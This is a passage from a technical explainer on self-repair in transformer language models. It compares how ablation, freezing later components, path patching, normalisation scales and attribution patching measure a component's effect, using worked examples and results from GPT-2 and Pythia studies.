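McDougall and colleagues use the same changes in direct contribution to assign credit for repair. Let $x_c$ be later head $c$'s contribution to the logit difference in the clean run and $y_c$ its contribution after they ablate the three name movers. The head's share of the repair is

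$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

where the sum runs over all heads after the name movers. The shares of 10.7 and 11.10 add up to 39%. McDougall and colleagues attribute almost all of this to copy suppression, because they find that the name movers entirely control what these two heads do on IOI prompts.

The 39% is a share of the repair done by attention heads, not of what the name movers lost. In the earlier worked example, N did $0.4/0.7$, or 57%, of the repair but restored only 40% of the 1.0 that A had contributed.

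The denominator is also a net total. If another head in that example had started to subtract 0.3, the total repair would fall to 0.4 and N's share would rise to 100%, even though N did not change. A share can exceed 100% or be negative.

The share also varies between models. Applying the formula to Gupta and colleagues' results gives their two copy suppressors 77% of the repair by heads in Pythia-410M, roughly none in the 1B and 1.4B models, and 52% to 64% in the three larger ones. The low values may be partly due to how Gupta and colleagues chose the heads. They took the two in each model that scored highest on a test for copy suppression, even if those scores were low. Still, the 39% figure is for GPT-2 small on one task and isn't a general estimate.

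### Why a percentage repaired can mislead

It is tempting to divide self-repair by the head's direct contribution and report, for example, that later components repaired 60% of the loss. This works for the 0.5 example but breaks down over many tokens, because most of the contributions are close to zero. Here are four made-up tokens for one head:

| Token | Direct contribution | Self-repair | Percentage repaired | Capped at 0–100% |
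|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 2,000% | 100% |
| 4 | −0.01 | 0.05 | −500% | 0% |

The average repair percentage is about 393%, although the head's two substantial contributions were 30% and 40% repaired. The head contributes almost nothing on tokens 3 and 4, so a small change in the logit produces a very large percentage.

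Rushing and Nanda responded to this problem by keeping only the tokens with the highest direct contributions and clipping each percentage to between 0 and 100%. In the example, clipping alone reduces the average to 42.5%, and keeping only the first two tokens gives 35%.

Capping introduces its own bias. If there is no systematic repair and noise produces ratios of +200% and −200% equally often, the true average is zero, but the capped values of 100% and 0% average to 50%. Capping also hides overcorrection and breakage. Rushing and Nanda's estimate that normalisation repairs about 30% of a head's direct contribution is a capped average. They warn that it could partly reflect repair exceeding the whole contribution in 30% of cases, and they treat the figure as a rough indication.

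Gupta and colleagues average the repair and the contribution across tokens before dividing one by the other. For the four tokens, this means dividing the total repair of 0.75 by the total contribution of 1.50, which gives 50%. Tokens with tiny contributions no longer dominate the result, but it doesn't show how much repair varies between tokens, and it becomes unstable if the contributions average out near zero.

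Reporting the raw amount in logits avoids division, but that amount also depends on the size of the head's direct contribution. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) tracks self-repair of name mover 9.9 while fine-tuning GPT-2 small on IOI prompts. The repair rises steadily and then shifts abruptly, which the paper suggests may reflect a growing number of backup heads. But the paper also finds that fine-tuning strengthens the heads in the circuit, so the repair may have grown because 9.9 contributes more. If its contribution doubled from 0.5 to 1.0 and later components always restored 60%, self-repair would double from 0.3 to 0.6 without any new backups. It helps to report the direct contribution alongside the repair.

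### Measuring a slope instead of a single ablation

Ahmad and colleagues argue that part of the irregularity comes from ablation itself. Zero, mean and resample ablation disturb a component by amounts that vary across prompts and that the researcher doesn't control. They propose instead to vary the size of the disturbance deliberately and measure how each later unit responds.

They asked four instruction-tuned models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved the activation of these neurons between its values on the two statements, using a number $\lambda$ that is 1 at the original value, 0 halfway and −1 at the partner's value. At each setting, they measured a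 later unit's contribution $E$ by swapping in that unit's activation from the partner statement. The results roughly followed a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda$$

A negative slope $\gamma$ means that the unit supports the verdict more as the main neurons' signal weakens, so it compensates. Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three settings also predicted the response at two new settings, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model.

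This suggests that repair is more regular than single ablations make it look, but it doesn't yet explain the scatter in Rushing and Nanda's results. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to averages over many statement pairs on one task, and they chose units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth. Most of the units they highlight are single neurons. Nobody has shown that the same lines would predict repair of a whole head from token to token in ordinary text.

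### Repair that the metric misses

Rushing and Nanda's metric detects only the repair of a head's direct contribution to the logits. Many heads, such as the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit, matter because other heads use their output.

Suppose head S adds nothing directly to the correct token's logit but enables a later head to add 1.0. If nothing replaces S, ablating it lowers the logit by 1.0. If a backup restores 0.7 of that, the logit falls by only 0.3. But because S's direct contribution was zero, the metric gives $-0.3 - 0 = -0.3$, which a researcher would record as slight downstream breakage and no repair.

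Rushing and Nanda call this a strong limitation of their work and don't know whether the mechanisms they found also repair these other roles. Ahmad and colleagues say that direct contributions are a less reliable guide further from the output. They think this is why earlier studies found compensating components only in late layers.

Researchers can also look for repair without using direct contributions. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) compares the effect of ablating attention scores jointly to the sum of their separate effects. An attention score determines how strongly a head attends from one token to another. The paper reports self-repair in Gemma-2, Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5 models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. In the example above, ablating S alone would lower the logit by 0.3 and ablating its backup alone would leave it unchanged,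 but ablating both would lower it by 1.0, which is 0.7 more than the sum of the separate effects.

Another option is to measure the model's behaviour. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) gives models random blocks of text that repeat, and measures how much better they predict the second copy than the first. Mean-ablating the five strongest induction heads removes only 4.7% of this improvement in GPT-2 medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 large, which the paper interprets as compensation. This measure includes every route by which the heads affect the output, but a small loss could also mean that many other induction heads were already doing the same work before the ablation.

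## What does freezing later components measure?

Self-repair happens because later components respond to an ablation. A researcher can prevent it by freezing those components, which means holding their outputs at the values from the unablated run. The remaining loss depends on which components the researcher freezes.

### Freezing everything after the ablated component

The fullest version of the procedure has four steps:

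1. Run the model on the prompt and save the output of every head and MLP, along with the final normalisation scale $\sigma$.
2. Run it again on the same prompt, replacing the chosen component's output $c$ with $\tilde{c}$.
3. At each later head and MLP, overwrite the new output with the saved one.
4. Divide the final residual stream by the saved $\sigma$, compute the logits and subtract the clean ones.

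With later components frozen, only the ablated component's term in the final sum differs from the clean run, so the change in the logit is the direct effect, $w_t \cdot (\tilde{c} - c) / \sigma$, where $w_t$ is the token's unembedding vector. Under zero ablation, this equals the negative of the component's direct contribution, which many papers call direct logit attribution. A researcher can compute that contribution from the clean run alone by taking the dot product of the component's output with $w_t$ and dividing by $\sigma$.

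Only the final normalisation scale has to be frozen separately, because step 3 discards everything the later layers compute, including their normalisation.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* that the shortcut skips everything later components do, so it assumes that whatever a component writes stays in the residual stream until the end.

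### Freezing only some of the later components

The four-step procedure is slower than direct logit attribution, but it lets the researcher leave some later components free. In the earlier worked example, A adds 1.0 to the logit, N cancels 0.4 of that, and B adds 0.3 only when A is missing. The clean logit is 0.6. Zero-ablating A gives a different loss for each choice of what to freeze:

| Frozen | A | N | B | Logit | Loss |
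|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N and B | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | 1.0 |
| B only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| N only | 0 | −0.4 | +0.3 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | +0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The loss of 1.0 is everything A wrote towards the answer. The loss of 0.6 is what A added to the clean output after N cancelled part of it, which is also what the model would lose if it had no backup. The loss of 0.3 is what the model actually loses when A is missing. Freezing only N is harder to justify, because it keeps N's cancellation in place after A's contribution is gone, while still letting B fill in.

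To get the 0.6, the researcher must already know that B is a backup and N is an eraser, which is more prior knowledge than the other figures require. In a real model, one component may also play both roles. For example, Rushing and Nanda found neurons in the same MLP layer that responded to an ablation in opposite directions. Freezing the layer stops all of these neurons from responding.

### Path patching

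Freezing a component stops it from responding to anything. Path patching is more selective, because it blocks a change along some routes but not others.

In the version Wang and colleagues used on the IOI circuit, the researcher picks a sending head and one or more receivers. They run the model on the original prompt, replacing the sender's output and freezing every other attention head so that the change can't reach a receiver through another head. The MLPs and normalisation steps can still respond. The researcher saves the values the receivers would have computed in this run. They then run the model on the original prompt again, substituting the saved values at the receivers only, and measure how far the logit difference moves.

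When the receiver is the end of the residual stream, the method measures the looser kind of "direct effect" that Wang and colleagues used to find the name movers. This effect may already include some lifted erasure, because the MLPs can respond. In the worked example, if N and B are both attention heads, the method freezes both and gives a loss of 1.0. If N is an MLP and B is a head, it gives 0.6. Two papers can therefore report different "direct effects" for the same head and both be correct.

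Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend the method to any set of routes. They illustrate it with a network of two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that each add to a running sum:

$$G(x) = x + f_0(x) + f_1(x + f_0(x))$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each route to the output. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give each appearance its own label:

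$$G(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = x_0 + f_0(x_1) + f_1(x_2 + f_0(x_3))$$

A researcher can feed a different input to some of the copies. Changing only $x_1$ gives the direct effect of resampling $f_0$, since $f_1$ still receives the original. Changing only $x_3$ gives the indirect effect, and changing both gives the total effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that their method is a deterministic version of the path-specific effect, which Judea Pearl defined for causal models in general. Freezing only B also measures a path-specific effect, because A's change reaches the output directly and through N, but not through B.

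They mainly use the method to test explanations of which routes through a model matter. If an explanation is correct, feeding unrelated text along all the other routes should leave the output unchanged. They tried this on induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence, in a model with two attention layers and no MLPs. In the standard account, an induction head uses a previous-token head's output to find the right position, then copies the token there. This account scored 28.2% on a scale where 0% is as inaccurate as saying the induction heads don't matter, and 100% reproduces the model's loss on every token.

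A refined account, which mainly added routes through first-layer heads that attend to their own position, explained 48.6%. When only the route that carries the copied token was considered, the refinement raised the figure from 64.1% to 86.2%. So even in a very small model, much of a well-known head's input arrives by routes that the standard account leaves out. A researcher who opens only the expected routes will miss any effects through the others.

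### Attribution graphs

A more recent method freezes quantities inside later components instead of their whole outputs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., Anthropic, 2025) replaces a model's MLPs with a more interpretable component called a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder represents the model's activity as a set of features, and a graph shows how these features influence one another on a given prompt.

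According to *Paper of the Day*, a published summary of the work, the method fixes the attention patterns (how strongly each head attends to each position) and the normalisation denominators at their values for the given prompt. This makes every interaction between features linear. *circuit-tracer*, a software library for the method, computes the direct effect of each active feature on every other feature and on the logits. Users can also test the graph of these effects by setting features to chosen values and observing how the model's output changes.

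A head with a frozen attention pattern can still pass on a change in the content at the positions it attends to, but it can't change how much it attends to each position. In the IOI circuit, McDougall and colleagues found that both negative heads and backup heads respond to a missing name mover by changing how strongly they attend to "Mary". Frozen attention patterns block both responses. An attribution graph of this task would therefore leave out much of the compensation that an ablation triggers, so its edges shouldn't be expected to predict the size of an ablation's effect.

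### Freezing one component to measure the repair it does

Freezing can also show which components do the repairing. Gong and colleagues ablate a set of components $S$, then repeat the ablation with one later component $u$ frozen at its clean output. Any further loss is repair that $u$ was carrying:

$$\text{repair}(u \mid S) = m(\text{ablate } S) - m(\text{ablate } S,\ \text{freeze } u)$$

Here $m$ is the output measure, such as the IOI logit difference. In the worked example, ablating A leaves a logit of 0.3. Freezing B as well lowers it to 0, so B accounts for 0.3 of the repair. Freezing N instead lowers it to −0.1, so N accounts for 0.4. The test counts both replacement and lifted erasure as repair, so a high score doesn't show that a component is a backup.

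Unlike Rushing and Nanda's metric, this test doesn't require $S$ or $u$ to write directly to the logits. In the earlier example of a head that affects the logit only through a later head, their metric missed the 0.7 that a backup restored. Freezing the backup makes the logit fall by a further 0.7, which reveals the compensation. Gong and colleagues therefore apply the test to S-inhibition, induction and duplicate-token heads as well as to name movers.

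#### Results on the IOI circuit

For the IOI circuit, they ablated the three name movers, which lowered the logit difference by only 0.28. They then froze eight more heads at a time at the final position. The table gives the further drop in logit difference, with the standard deviation over four samples of prompts.

| Heads frozen | Further loss |
|---|---|
| Eight documented backups | 0.57 ± 0.09 |
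| Eight heads chosen by conditional co-ablation | 0.90 ± 0.07 |
| Eight random heads | 0.27 ± 0.37 |
| Eight heads most correlated in activity with the name movers | 1.97 ± 0.06 |

The documented backups do help repair the damage, since freezing their response reduces the model's performance twice as much as the original ablation did. But the results for random sets vary so much that freezing a single one could plausibly reduce it as much as freezing the backups. The heads chosen by conditional co-ablation, which selects components that matter more once the name movers are removed, stand out more clearly from the random sets, though only four of them are documented backups.

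A larger loss from freezing a set of heads doesn't mean that the set identifies the backups better. Freezing the eight heads most correlated with the name movers caused the largest loss, 1.97, although only three of them are documented backups. Gong and colleagues also froze the heads whose direct contribution grew most after the ablation. This set repeatedly included the negative head 10.7, and freezing the set caused a loss of 1.62. Freezing 10.7 keeps it suppressing "Mary" at full strength, so some of the 1.62 probably comes from blocking lifted erasure. Gong and colleagues say that these losses show whether a set of heads contributes to the repair, but not what share of the total it contributes.

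The backups' result is also smaller than their direct contributions would suggest. After the name movers were ablated, the backups' direct contribution rose by 1.11, almost twice the 0.57 that the model loses when they are frozen. A likely reason is that freezing the backups triggers further compensation. Components after the backups can still respond, and the negative heads, for example, can suppress "Mary" even less. Part of the 1.11 may also come from the changed normalisation scale, which this freeze doesn't reverse.

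Freezing a backup is milder than ablating it, because a frozen backup keeps its output from the clean run and loses only its response to the damage. With the name movers ablated and the backups frozen, the total loss is 0.28 + 0.57 = 0.85. When Gong and colleagues ablated all eleven heads, the loss was 1.30. The extra 0.45 comes from removing the backups' clean-run output and from any difference in how the rest of the model responds.

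The test gives zero for any head that runs before or alongside the ablated ones. All eight backups are in layers 9 to 11, and the earliest name movers are in layer 9. Ablating the name movers doesn't change the input to a layer-9 backup, so its output is the same whether or not the researcher freezes it.

### Direct and total effects of a successor head

Gould and colleagues measured the direct, indirect and total effects of head 12.0 in Pythia-1.4B under two kinds of ablation. This head is a successor head. When it attends to a token from an ordered series, such as "Monday", it raises the logit of the next one, "Tuesday".

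They took 128 random passages of 512 tokens from The Pile and kept the positions where ablating the head increased the model's loss, the penalty for giving the true next token a low probability. They sorted these positions by what the head appeared to be doing. The head continued series, completed acronyms, copied earlier tokens and favoured numbers larger than a number already in the text. The table shows how much of the total increase in loss came from positions where the next token continued a series.

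| Effect measured | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 38.2% | 33% |
| Total | 27% | 30% |
| Indirect | 6.5% | 5.8% |

The share falls from 38.2% to 27% when later components are free to respond, but this doesn't show that they repaired some of the damage, because the percentages are shares of different totals. If the direct effect increased the loss by 10 units overall and the total effect by 20, the part due to continuing a series would rise from 3.8 units to 5.4 even though its share fell. Either self-repair on these positions or downstream breakage on other text could lower the share. Under resample ablation the share falls by only three percentage points, so the choice of replacement value matters about as much here as whether later components can respond.

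The indirect row is more informative. Under either kind of ablation, only about 6% of the loss that the head prevents by influencing later components comes from continuing a series. Gould and colleagues infer that these downstream effects are not very important for this behaviour. The head seems to write the next item directly to the output, much as a name mover writes a name. To show that the head's direct effect is also larger than its indirect effect, they would need to compare amounts of loss, not just shares.

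The paper's main text calls its measurement a direct effect, but it describes the procedure that the appendix gives for an indirect effect, which restores the head's original output at the end of the model. The results suggest that the label is right and the description is a mistake, because the main experiment found 38.2%, while the appendix reports 6.5% for an indirect effect under the same mean ablation.

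### Components that matter without a direct effect

The most obvious objection to freezing all later components is that it hides any effect a component has by supplying information to them. The early layers in the model that McGrath and colleagues studied supply information in this way.

The successor head, for example, works on the output of the first MLP layer, and ablating certain single neurons in that layer makes the head less likely to produce the right successor. To see whether the layer's output already contained the answer, Gould and colleagues decoded it with the tuned lens, which estimates the best prediction available at a given depth. The decoded prediction was the correct successor less than 1% of the time. After "Sunday", for instance, it was "morning". Direct logit attribution would therefore give this layer little credit for the task, although the successor head depends on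 it.

Defenders of the method can reply that the logits don't have to be the receiver. With path patching, a researcher can measure the first MLP's direct effect on the successor head and then the head's direct effect on the logits. Wang and colleagues did this in the IOI circuit, using the inputs of other heads as receivers. McGrath and colleagues also note that, apart from normalisation, every change in the logits must come through some component's direct effect. A full freeze identifies the components that write the answer, and path patching can trace what those components depend on. But this chain of measurements doesn't give a single score for ranking an early MLP against a late head.

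### Contributions that later components erase

Freezing can also overstate a component's importance. In the worked example, the full freeze gives A a loss of 1.0, even though 0.4 of what A wrote never reached the output.

Janiak and colleagues found a strong case of this in GELU-4L, a small model with four layers. They tracked how much of one head's output $b$ was still present in the residual stream $a$ at each depth, using the projection ratio

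$$\text{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

A ratio of 1 means the output is fully present, and 0 means it is gone. For head 0.2, the ratio was about 1 from when the head wrote its output until the end of layer 1, then fell to 0.12 after the attention heads in layer 2 ran. Six of those eight heads wrote in the opposite direction to head 0.2.

To test whether these six heads were responding to head 0.2, Janiak and colleagues subtracted head 0.2's output from their value inputs, which determine what content a head moves. The ratio then stayed at 0.91, so most of the cancellation depended on head 0.2. The cancellation is therefore erasure in Rushing and Nanda's sense.

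Direct logit attribution does not account for this. On 30 passages from the training data, Janiak and colleagues compared the contributions of head 0.2 and the erasure to the logit difference between the model's top two predictions. On average, the erasing heads removed about 61% of what head 0.2 appeared to add.

Janiak and colleagues then built four prompts to show how misleading the attribution can be. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", where the model prefers "bottom" to "top". Direct logit attribution indicates that head 0.2 favours "bottom". But the attribution hardly changed when they gave the head unrelated text as input, so the head favours "bottom" whatever the text is about. Replacing the input strongly affected other heads with high attributions on the same prompts.

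The cupboard result comes from comparing the head's output to zero, not from freezing later components. Under resample ablation, the replacement output contributes about as much towards "bottom" as the original does, so $\tilde{c} - c$ contributes almost nothing towards "bottom" and the direct effect is close to zero. Mean ablation should give a similar result for a head whose output varies this little.

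Changing the replacement value doesn't account for erasure, because later components can cancel a head's output even when it varies with the prompt. The researcher has to let the erasing components respond, as in the worked example, where freezing only B gives 0.6. Janiak and colleagues recommend combining direct logit attribution with activation patching, which also captures indirect effects, and testing prompts with different correct answers so that spurious contributions average out.

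Direct logit attribution still adds up correctly when there is erasure. It gives A +1.0 and N −0.4, which sum to the clean logit of 0.6. But it is a mistake to treat A's +1.0 alone as what the output gained from A. How often this matters is uncertain, since Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one small model. McGrath and colleagues also found erasure in the late MLPs of a much larger model, and concluded that a layer's output can't be interpreted from its direct effect alone if a later MLP will undo part of it.

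### Activations that no input would produce

Another objection is that a frozen run is artificial. When N and B are both frozen, N keeps subtracting 0.4 to cancel an output that A no longer produces, and the logit falls to −0.4. The frozen model therefore does worse than a model with all three components ablated, which would have a logit of 0.

Rushing and Nanda have the same worry about ablation in general. An ablation can create a combination of activations that no input would produce. The model wasn't trained on such combinations, so its response may be erratic and hard to interpret. They suspect that some apparent self-repair is a side effect of this.

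Freezing all later components largely avoids erratic responses, because it discards whatever those components compute. The result is the clean sum with one term replaced. The −0.4 therefore describes the clean run and doesn't predict how the model would behave without A.

The objection applies more strongly to partial freezes. In Gong and colleagues' test, components after the frozen backups receive a residual stream in which the name movers are missing but the backups' outputs are those they produce when the name movers are present. The measured repair includes those components' reactions to this mixture. An ordinary ablation has the same weakness, and it exposes every later component to the unusual input. Rushing and Nanda therefore suggest path patching, freezing the normalisation scale and avoiding zero ablation as ways to keep an intervention closer to the model's normal activity.

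Even if it is artificial, an unfrozen ablation matches what happens when a developer prunes a head to save computation. The later components can respond to the change, so the developer should expect the loss of 0.3, which includes their response.

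## What changes when normalisation is held fixed, in ablations and in gradients?

The final normalisation can repair part of an ablation's damage on its own. When Rushing and Nanda ablated a last-layer head in Pythia-1B, froze every later component and let only the normalisation scale respond, the model recovered a significant part of the loss. They had expected later heads and MLPs to do nearly all of the repair.

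### The last-layer formula

Suppose a researcher replaces the output $c$ of a last-layer head with $\tilde{c}$, in a model where no other component reads that output. The final residual stream changes from $r$ to $r + \tilde{c} - c$, and its normalisation scale changes from $\sigma$ to $\tilde{\sigma}$. Leaving aside LayerNorm's constant offset, a token's clean logit is $w \cdot r / \sigma$. After the ablation, the logit is

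$$\frac{w \cdot r}{\tilde{\sigma}} + \frac{w \cdot (\tilde{c} - c)}{\tilde{\sigma}} = \frac{\sigma}{\tilde{\sigma}}\,\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\tilde{\sigma}}\,\Delta d$$

Here "logit" is the clean value and $\Delta d = w \cdot (\tilde{c} - c)/\sigma$ is the change in the head's direct contribution, measured at the clean scale. Subtracting the clean logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\tilde{\sigma}} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\tilde{\sigma}}\,\Delta d$$

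If the scale doesn't change, the first term is zero and the logit changes by exactly $\Delta d$. If the ablation shortens the stream, the ratio $\sigma/\tilde{\sigma}$ is above 1, and the model amplifies everything that remains.

If the clean logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and the ratio is 1.02, then the first term is $0.02 \times 15 = 0.30$ and the second is $1.02 \times (-0.5) = -0.51$. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so the change in normalisation offsets 0.29 of the drop without any later component. Dividing the ablated stream by the saved $\sigma$ gives the full drop of 0.5.

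The first term depends on the whole logit, not on the head's contribution to it. If the head had contributed only 0.1, with the same change in scale, the logit would have risen by about 0.2. At a contribution of about 0.29, the logit would not have changed. This is one reason the repair is so erratic as a percentage of the head's contribution.

The rescaling multiplies every logit by the same factor, so it widens or narrows the gaps between logits without changing which token the model ranks first. Rushing and Nanda point out that if two tokens are 10 logits apart, a ratio of 1.02 widens the gap by 0.2. The same ratio would add only 0.05 to the IOI logit difference of 2.57 in GPT-2 small. How much normalisation seems to matter therefore depends partly on the output measure, because the same ratio changes a large single logit by much more than a modest logit difference.

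### Why ablating a head shortens the residual stream

The scale is proportional to the length of the residual stream (after LayerNorm has subtracted the mean, in models that use it). Write $q$ for everything in the stream except the head's output, so that $r = q + c$. Then

$$\lVert r \rVert^2 = \lVert q \rVert^2 + 2\,q \cdot c + \lVert c \rVert^2$$

Zero ablation removes the last two terms. Resample ablation replaces them with the corresponding terms for the replacement output, $2\,q \cdot \tilde{c} + \lVert \tilde{c} \rVert^2$. Rushing and Nanda's explanation concerns the middle term. The outputs of different components are often correlated, so a head's output tends to point partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream. An output taken from unrelated text is unlikely to do so.

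Suppose $q$ has length 10, $c$ has length 2, and $q \cdot c = 2$. The squared length of the clean stream is then $100 + 4 + 4 = 108$. Zero ablation reduces it to 100, so the ratio $\sigma/\tilde{\sigma}$ is $\sqrt{108/100}$, or about 1.04. Replacing $c$ with a vector of the same length perpendicular to $q$ reduces it to 104, so the ratio is about 1.02. Zero ablation changes the ratio more because it also removes the head's own squared length.

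Rushing and Nanda measured this ratio for head 11.2 in Pythia-160M, a last-layer head they picked because it shows the effect well. As in their other tests, they kept only the 2% of tokens with the highest direct contribution.

| Ablation of head 11.2 | Selected tokens on which the ratio exceeded 1 |
|---|---|
| Resample | 90.66% |
| Mean | 98.75% |
| Zero | 100% |

The selection probably makes the effect stronger. When one head strongly predicts the next token, other components are likely to predict it too, so their outputs align. The percentages also count how often the stream became shorter, not by how much.

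Zero-ablating 11.0, another last-layer head in the same model, shortened the residual stream by around 5%. With a clean logit of 15, a 5% reduction in length would add 0.79 to the logit, more than offsetting the loss of a contribution of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda found tokens where zero-ablating a head with a positive direct contribution raised the logit. A researcher who relied on the ablation would conclude that such a head was harmful.

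Zero ablation doesn't always change the scale much more than other methods do. In GPT-2 small, Rushing and Nanda found that it did for one last-layer head, but that all three methods had similar effects for another. Switching to resample ablation therefore reduces the problem but doesn't reliably solve it. Freezing the final scale solves it completely for a last-layer head in a model like Pythia, because nothing else can respond to the ablation.

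### How large is normalisation's share?

Rushing and Nanda's capped average of about 30% is a share of the head's direct contribution, although they describe it in their discussion as a share of self-repair. The two shares can differ considerably. In the example with a logit of 15, normalisation restores 58% of what the head contributed but accounts for 100% of the self-repair.

Gupta and colleagues' results for Pythia models on IOI prompts, tabulated earlier, are lower, with normalisation restoring 1% to 15% of the lost contribution and doing 4% to 19% of the total repair. One likely reason is that they measured a logit difference, which gives the rescaling less to amplify. They also averaged before dividing and didn't cap anything.

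#### Freezing every LayerNorm in GPT-2 small

Gong and colleagues tested whether rescaling could explain the results of conditional co-ablation, which ranks heads by how much the effect of ablating them grows once the name movers are removed. They judged the ranking by its AUC, the probability that it places a random documented backup head above a random other head.

They recorded the denominator of every LayerNorm in the clean run and reused these values in the ablated runs. The AUC rose from 0.941 to 0.983. The backups' average growth fell from 0.076 to 0.062, so they kept about 81% of it. The other heads' average growth fell from roughly zero to −0.030.

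The changing denominators had therefore raised the scores of both groups, but those of the irrelevant heads more, so freezing them removed some real signal and even more background. When Gong and colleagues also froze the mean that LayerNorm subtracts, the AUC was 0.978, so the denominator accounts for the improvement.

Freezing every LayerNorm blocks an effect that the last-layer formula omits. Each attention layer and MLP reads a normalised copy of the stream, so when an ablation reduces the stream's norm, later components receive a magnified version of what remains and may respond to it. Rushing and Nanda attribute only the final rescaling to normalisation, so they would count those responses as repair by heads and MLPs.

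#### Interventions that don't delete anything

Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation played a much smaller role in their true-or-false experiment, where moving the verdict neurons' activations changes what later neurons contribute. They call this change recruitment. They checked how much of it the final normalisation could explain, using 50 pairs of statements in each of three models.

If only the scale had changed, every contribution would be multiplied by $g = \sigma/\tilde{\sigma}$. A neuron that contributed $E^0$ in the clean run would then show a recruitment of

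$$R = (g - 1)\,E^0$$

One neuron in Qwen2.5-7B contributed −2.86 on true statements, so it opposed the correct verdict. At the strongest setting, $g$ was 0.89, so rescaling alone would produce a recruitment of $(-0.11) \times (-2.86)$, or about +0.31. The observed recruitment was +6.94, so rescaling explains at most 4.5% of it, the highest share among the three neurons that Ahmad and colleagues audited. In half of their comparisons, the change expected from rescaling was in the wrong direction.

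The neuron's contribution also changed sign, from opposing the verdict to supporting it at +4.08, and multiplying by a positive factor can't change a number's sign. The 4.5% comes from a setting far beyond naturally occurring activations. When the verdict neurons were set to their values on the opposite statement, the share never exceeded 0.6%.

These results don't carry over to ordinary ablations, as Ahmad and colleagues say. Their intervention replaces one output with another, and at the stronger settings the replacement is larger than the original. The squared-length term then outweighs the loss of alignment, and the stream can become longer. This happened for Qwen on true statements, where a ratio of 0.89 means the scale grew by about 12%. They therefore still recommend freezing the denominators in any experiment that deletes a component.

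The three headline figures are shares of different quantities:

| Study | Intervention | Normalisation examined | Its share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | Resample-ablating one head | Final | About 30% | The head's direct contribution, capped on each token |
| Gong and colleagues | Zero-ablating the name movers and each other head in turn | Every LayerNorm | About 19% | Growth in the effect of ablating the backups |
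| Ahmad and colleagues | Moving the verdict neurons' activations | Final | At most 4.5% | Change in a later neuron's contribution |

Normalisation could restore 30% of what a head contributed and still have little effect on how a particular backup responds. The amount restored depends mainly on the sizes of the logit and the residual stream, while the backup's response depends mainly on what it computes from its input.

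### Gradients already include the rescaling

Ablating every component separately can be too expensive. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, note that a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives Chinchilla 70B about 2.7 billion neuron activations to test, each of which requires a separate run. A common shortcut is attribution patching. It estimates the effect of replacing $c$ with $\tilde{c}$ from the slope of the output measure $Y$:

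$$\text{estimated effect} = (\tilde{c} - c) \cdot \frac{\partial Y}{\partial c}$$

Two forward passes, one on each prompt, and one backward pass give an estimate for every component at once. But the gradient also passes through the normalisation steps, so the estimate includes some self-repair even without an ablation.

For a last-layer head in a model with RMSNorm, differentiating $w \cdot r/\sigma$ gives the estimated effect of zero ablation:

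$$-c \cdot \frac{\partial\,\text{logit}}{\partial r} = -\frac{w \cdot c}{\sigma} + \text{logit}\,\frac{c \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

The first term is the direct effect. The second is a linear estimate of the amplification. For a positive logit, it offsets the loss whenever the head's output points along the residual stream.

Doubling the whole stream would also double $\sigma$ and leave the logit unchanged, so the logit has no slope in the direction of $r$. Since $r$ is the sum of the embedding and every component's output, the estimated losses along the direct route to the logits must add up to zero, even if the logit is 15. Treating $\sigma$ as a constant in the backward pass removes the second term, and the estimated losses then add up to 15.

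### Softmax redistributes attention

The attention heads contain another step that divides by a total. For each position, a head computes a score $a_j$ for every position it can attend to, and softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$s_j = \frac{e^{a_j}}{\sum_k e^{a_k}}$$

The head outputs the average of the value vectors at those positions, weighted by $s_j$. The weights sum to one, so lowering one score raises the other weights.

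*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* shows how this can hide an influential score. In its example, three positions have values 1, 1 and 0, and the first two share all the attention.

| Scores ablated | Attention weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 |
| First | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Second | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| First and second | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

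Ablating either score alone has no effect, because softmax moves the weight to a position that holds the same information. Ablating both changes the output from 1 to 0. The paper calls this attention self-repair and compares it to Judea Pearl's firing squad example. If two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot would kill, stopping one soldier doesn't save the prisoner, so each shot seems to have no effect when considered alone.

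This could happen with an induction head when a phrase has occurred twice before and the same token followed it both times. The induction head needs the previous-token head's signal at only one of those occurrences, so disrupting the signal at the other may have no effect. Ablating the induction head's whole output would still reveal its importance, because that removes the contributions from both positions. Attention self-repair therefore mainly hides the importance of components that determine where a head attends.

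#### Why the gradient vanishes

A gradient has the same blind spot. Let $z$ be the output logit and let $g_k = \partial z/\partial s_k$ be its sensitivity to the weight on position $k$. Raising the score $a_j$ increases its own weight at the rate $s_j(1 - s_j)$ and lowers every other weight $s_k$ at the rate $s_j s_k$. Adding up these effects gives

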